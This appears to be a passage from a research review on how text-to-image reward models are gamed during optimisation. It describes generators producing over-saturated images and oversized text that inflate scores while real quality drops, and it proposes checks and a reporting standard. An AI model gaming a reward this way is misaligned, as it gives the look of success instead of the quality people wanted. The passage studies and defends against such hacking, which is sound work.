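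These tests may exaggerate the practical problem, because a reward model normally compares two images for one prompt. *DPOK* (2023) reports such a test on generated images, with human labels for prompts about colour, number, location and composition. ImageReward's accuracy was 74% to 86% on these four types but only 65% on complex prompts from real users. A generated image that gets the layout wrong may have other defects that lower its score.

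Random mistakes also matter less when there are many prompts. Suppose one sampler is better on 70% of prompts, and a reward model picks the wrong image 40% of the time at random. It will pick that sampler's image on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of prompts, and 1,000 prompts are usually enough to detect this difference from 50%. But if the mistakes favour a look that one sampler produces, adding prompts makes the wrong answer look more certain.

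Optimisation tends to produce such systematic mistakes. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, on several rewards and tracked others. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated images. HPS and the aesthetic score rose, but composition and consistency with the prompt got worse. Training on an object detector, or on a vision-language model that checks images against the prompt, produced simple scenes centred on the required objects. Those two rewards rose while preference and aesthetic scores fell.

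Held-out rewards of a different type therefore detected the damage in these runs. The aesthetic score did not detect it for HPS, which suggests that both give higher scores to images with strong colour. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images remained over-saturated.

All the trained models also produced structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether rewards penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible artifacts and one without. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

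| Reward | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the flawed image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' detector, a vision-language model whose instructions were tuned on about 200 images. Adding it to training on HPS raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. It could be just as useful for checking images independently, as long as it isn't also used to steer their generation.

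### What other checks add

Object and text checks depend less on taste than preference models do. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, the GenEval reward is 1 if the image passes every check for the prompt and 0 otherwise, and the text reward is based on how much of the required wording a text-recognition program finds. *CARINOX* (2025) describes two checks that turn the prompt into questions, TIFA and VQAScore, and notes that VQAScore agrees more closely with human judgments. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses a checklist for each prompt. These methods can catch a missing object that a preference model overlooks, but they ignore faults in anything the prompt doesn't mention.

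In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to write legible text, using either their own method, GDRO, or Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. With Flow-GRPO, the model learned to make the writing huge, which scored well with the text-recognition program but crowded out the rest of the picture. The program also gave only 0.50 to a slanted sign that people could read correctly.

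Wang and colleagues then used UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge, to grade alignment with the prompt, coherence and style from 1 to 5. They combined the text reward r with the average grade u in a corrected score:

corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

They also asked 21 people to pick the best image in each of 20 groups.

| Model | Text reward | Average grade | Corrected score | People's pick for quality |
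|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 3.43 | 0.449 | 33% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 3.42 | 0.570 | 34% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 3.40 | 0.548 | 18% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 3.29 | 0.481 | 8% |

The remaining votes were ties. The judge's grades fall as people's approval falls, but not in proportion. The earlier Flow-GRPO model scored only 0.03 points below the base model, although people picked it about half as often. The alignment grade was also misleading on GenEval, where it rose from 3.30 to 3.45 as the images lost detail. The prompts named only objects, so the missing detail did not lower the grade.

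The corrected score correctly ranks the later Flow-GRPO model below the earlier one, which the text reward does not. But this ranking depends on the 3 in the formula, and with a 2 the later model would score higher. The corrected score also ranks the later model above the base model, even though people picked the base model's images four times as often for quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't measure the extent of hacking precisely. They also dropped the alignment grade from the GenEval version because it rose with hacking, which they could do only because they already knew that hacking had increased.

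Comparing an image with the base model's image for the same prompt can reveal changes that aren't apparent from one image alone. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* checks single images for faults such as garbled text, and compares pairs of images to detect drift from the base model. Such pairs are easy to make for a sampler, because the unchanged base model is always available.

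Human comparison comes closest to what the rewards are meant to measure, and Ba and colleagues define reward hacking by people's judgements. But people disagree most when the methods are similar. In Wu and colleagues' data, people agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion v2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with v1.4. A study needs about 800 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true 55% preference for one sampler. Wang and colleagues collected 420 votes per question, but on only 20 prompts. People who see only one image per method also can't notice a loss of variety.

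### A reporting standard

The evidence supports a fuller report than a table of average rewards. In addition to comparing samplers at equal target scores, researchers should:

1. **Describe how the rewards are related.** Give each reward's starting network, prompts and image sources, and list close relatives of the target separately from held-out rewards.
2. **Include a different kind of check.** Use an object, text or question-based check suited to the prompts, and an artifact check that played no part in the steering.
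3. **Measure variety within each prompt.** Generate several images per prompt in separate runs, take one from each run, and report the base model's variety alongside.
4. **Test the judges.** Compare their choices with people's on a sample of the images in the study. *Flash-BoN* recommends such inspection because an old reward model may not be able to rank a newer generator's images.
5. **Show the separate scores.** A corrected score can accompany them but shouldn't replace them.
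6. **Ask people at several steering strengths.** Use many prompts, hide which method made which image, include the base model, and show several images per prompt.

The last item matters because quality can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. *ROCM* (2025) found this pattern when fine-tuning image generators with a progressively weaker pull towards the base model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an imperfect reward more and more strongly eventually reduces true quality, even when the method only selects among a model's outputs. Its proofs concern language models, but image samplers that keep the best of many candidates use the same kind of selection.

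Measuring variety can take a lot of computing time. Passaro and colleagues generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts, which takes 16,384 runs. At the speeds Singhal and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion v1.5, that would take four-particle Feynman-Kac steering about 37 hours without gradients and 250 hours with gradients. Generating 16 images for each of 50 prompts would take about 2 and 12 hours, which is practical for most of the samplers in this field.
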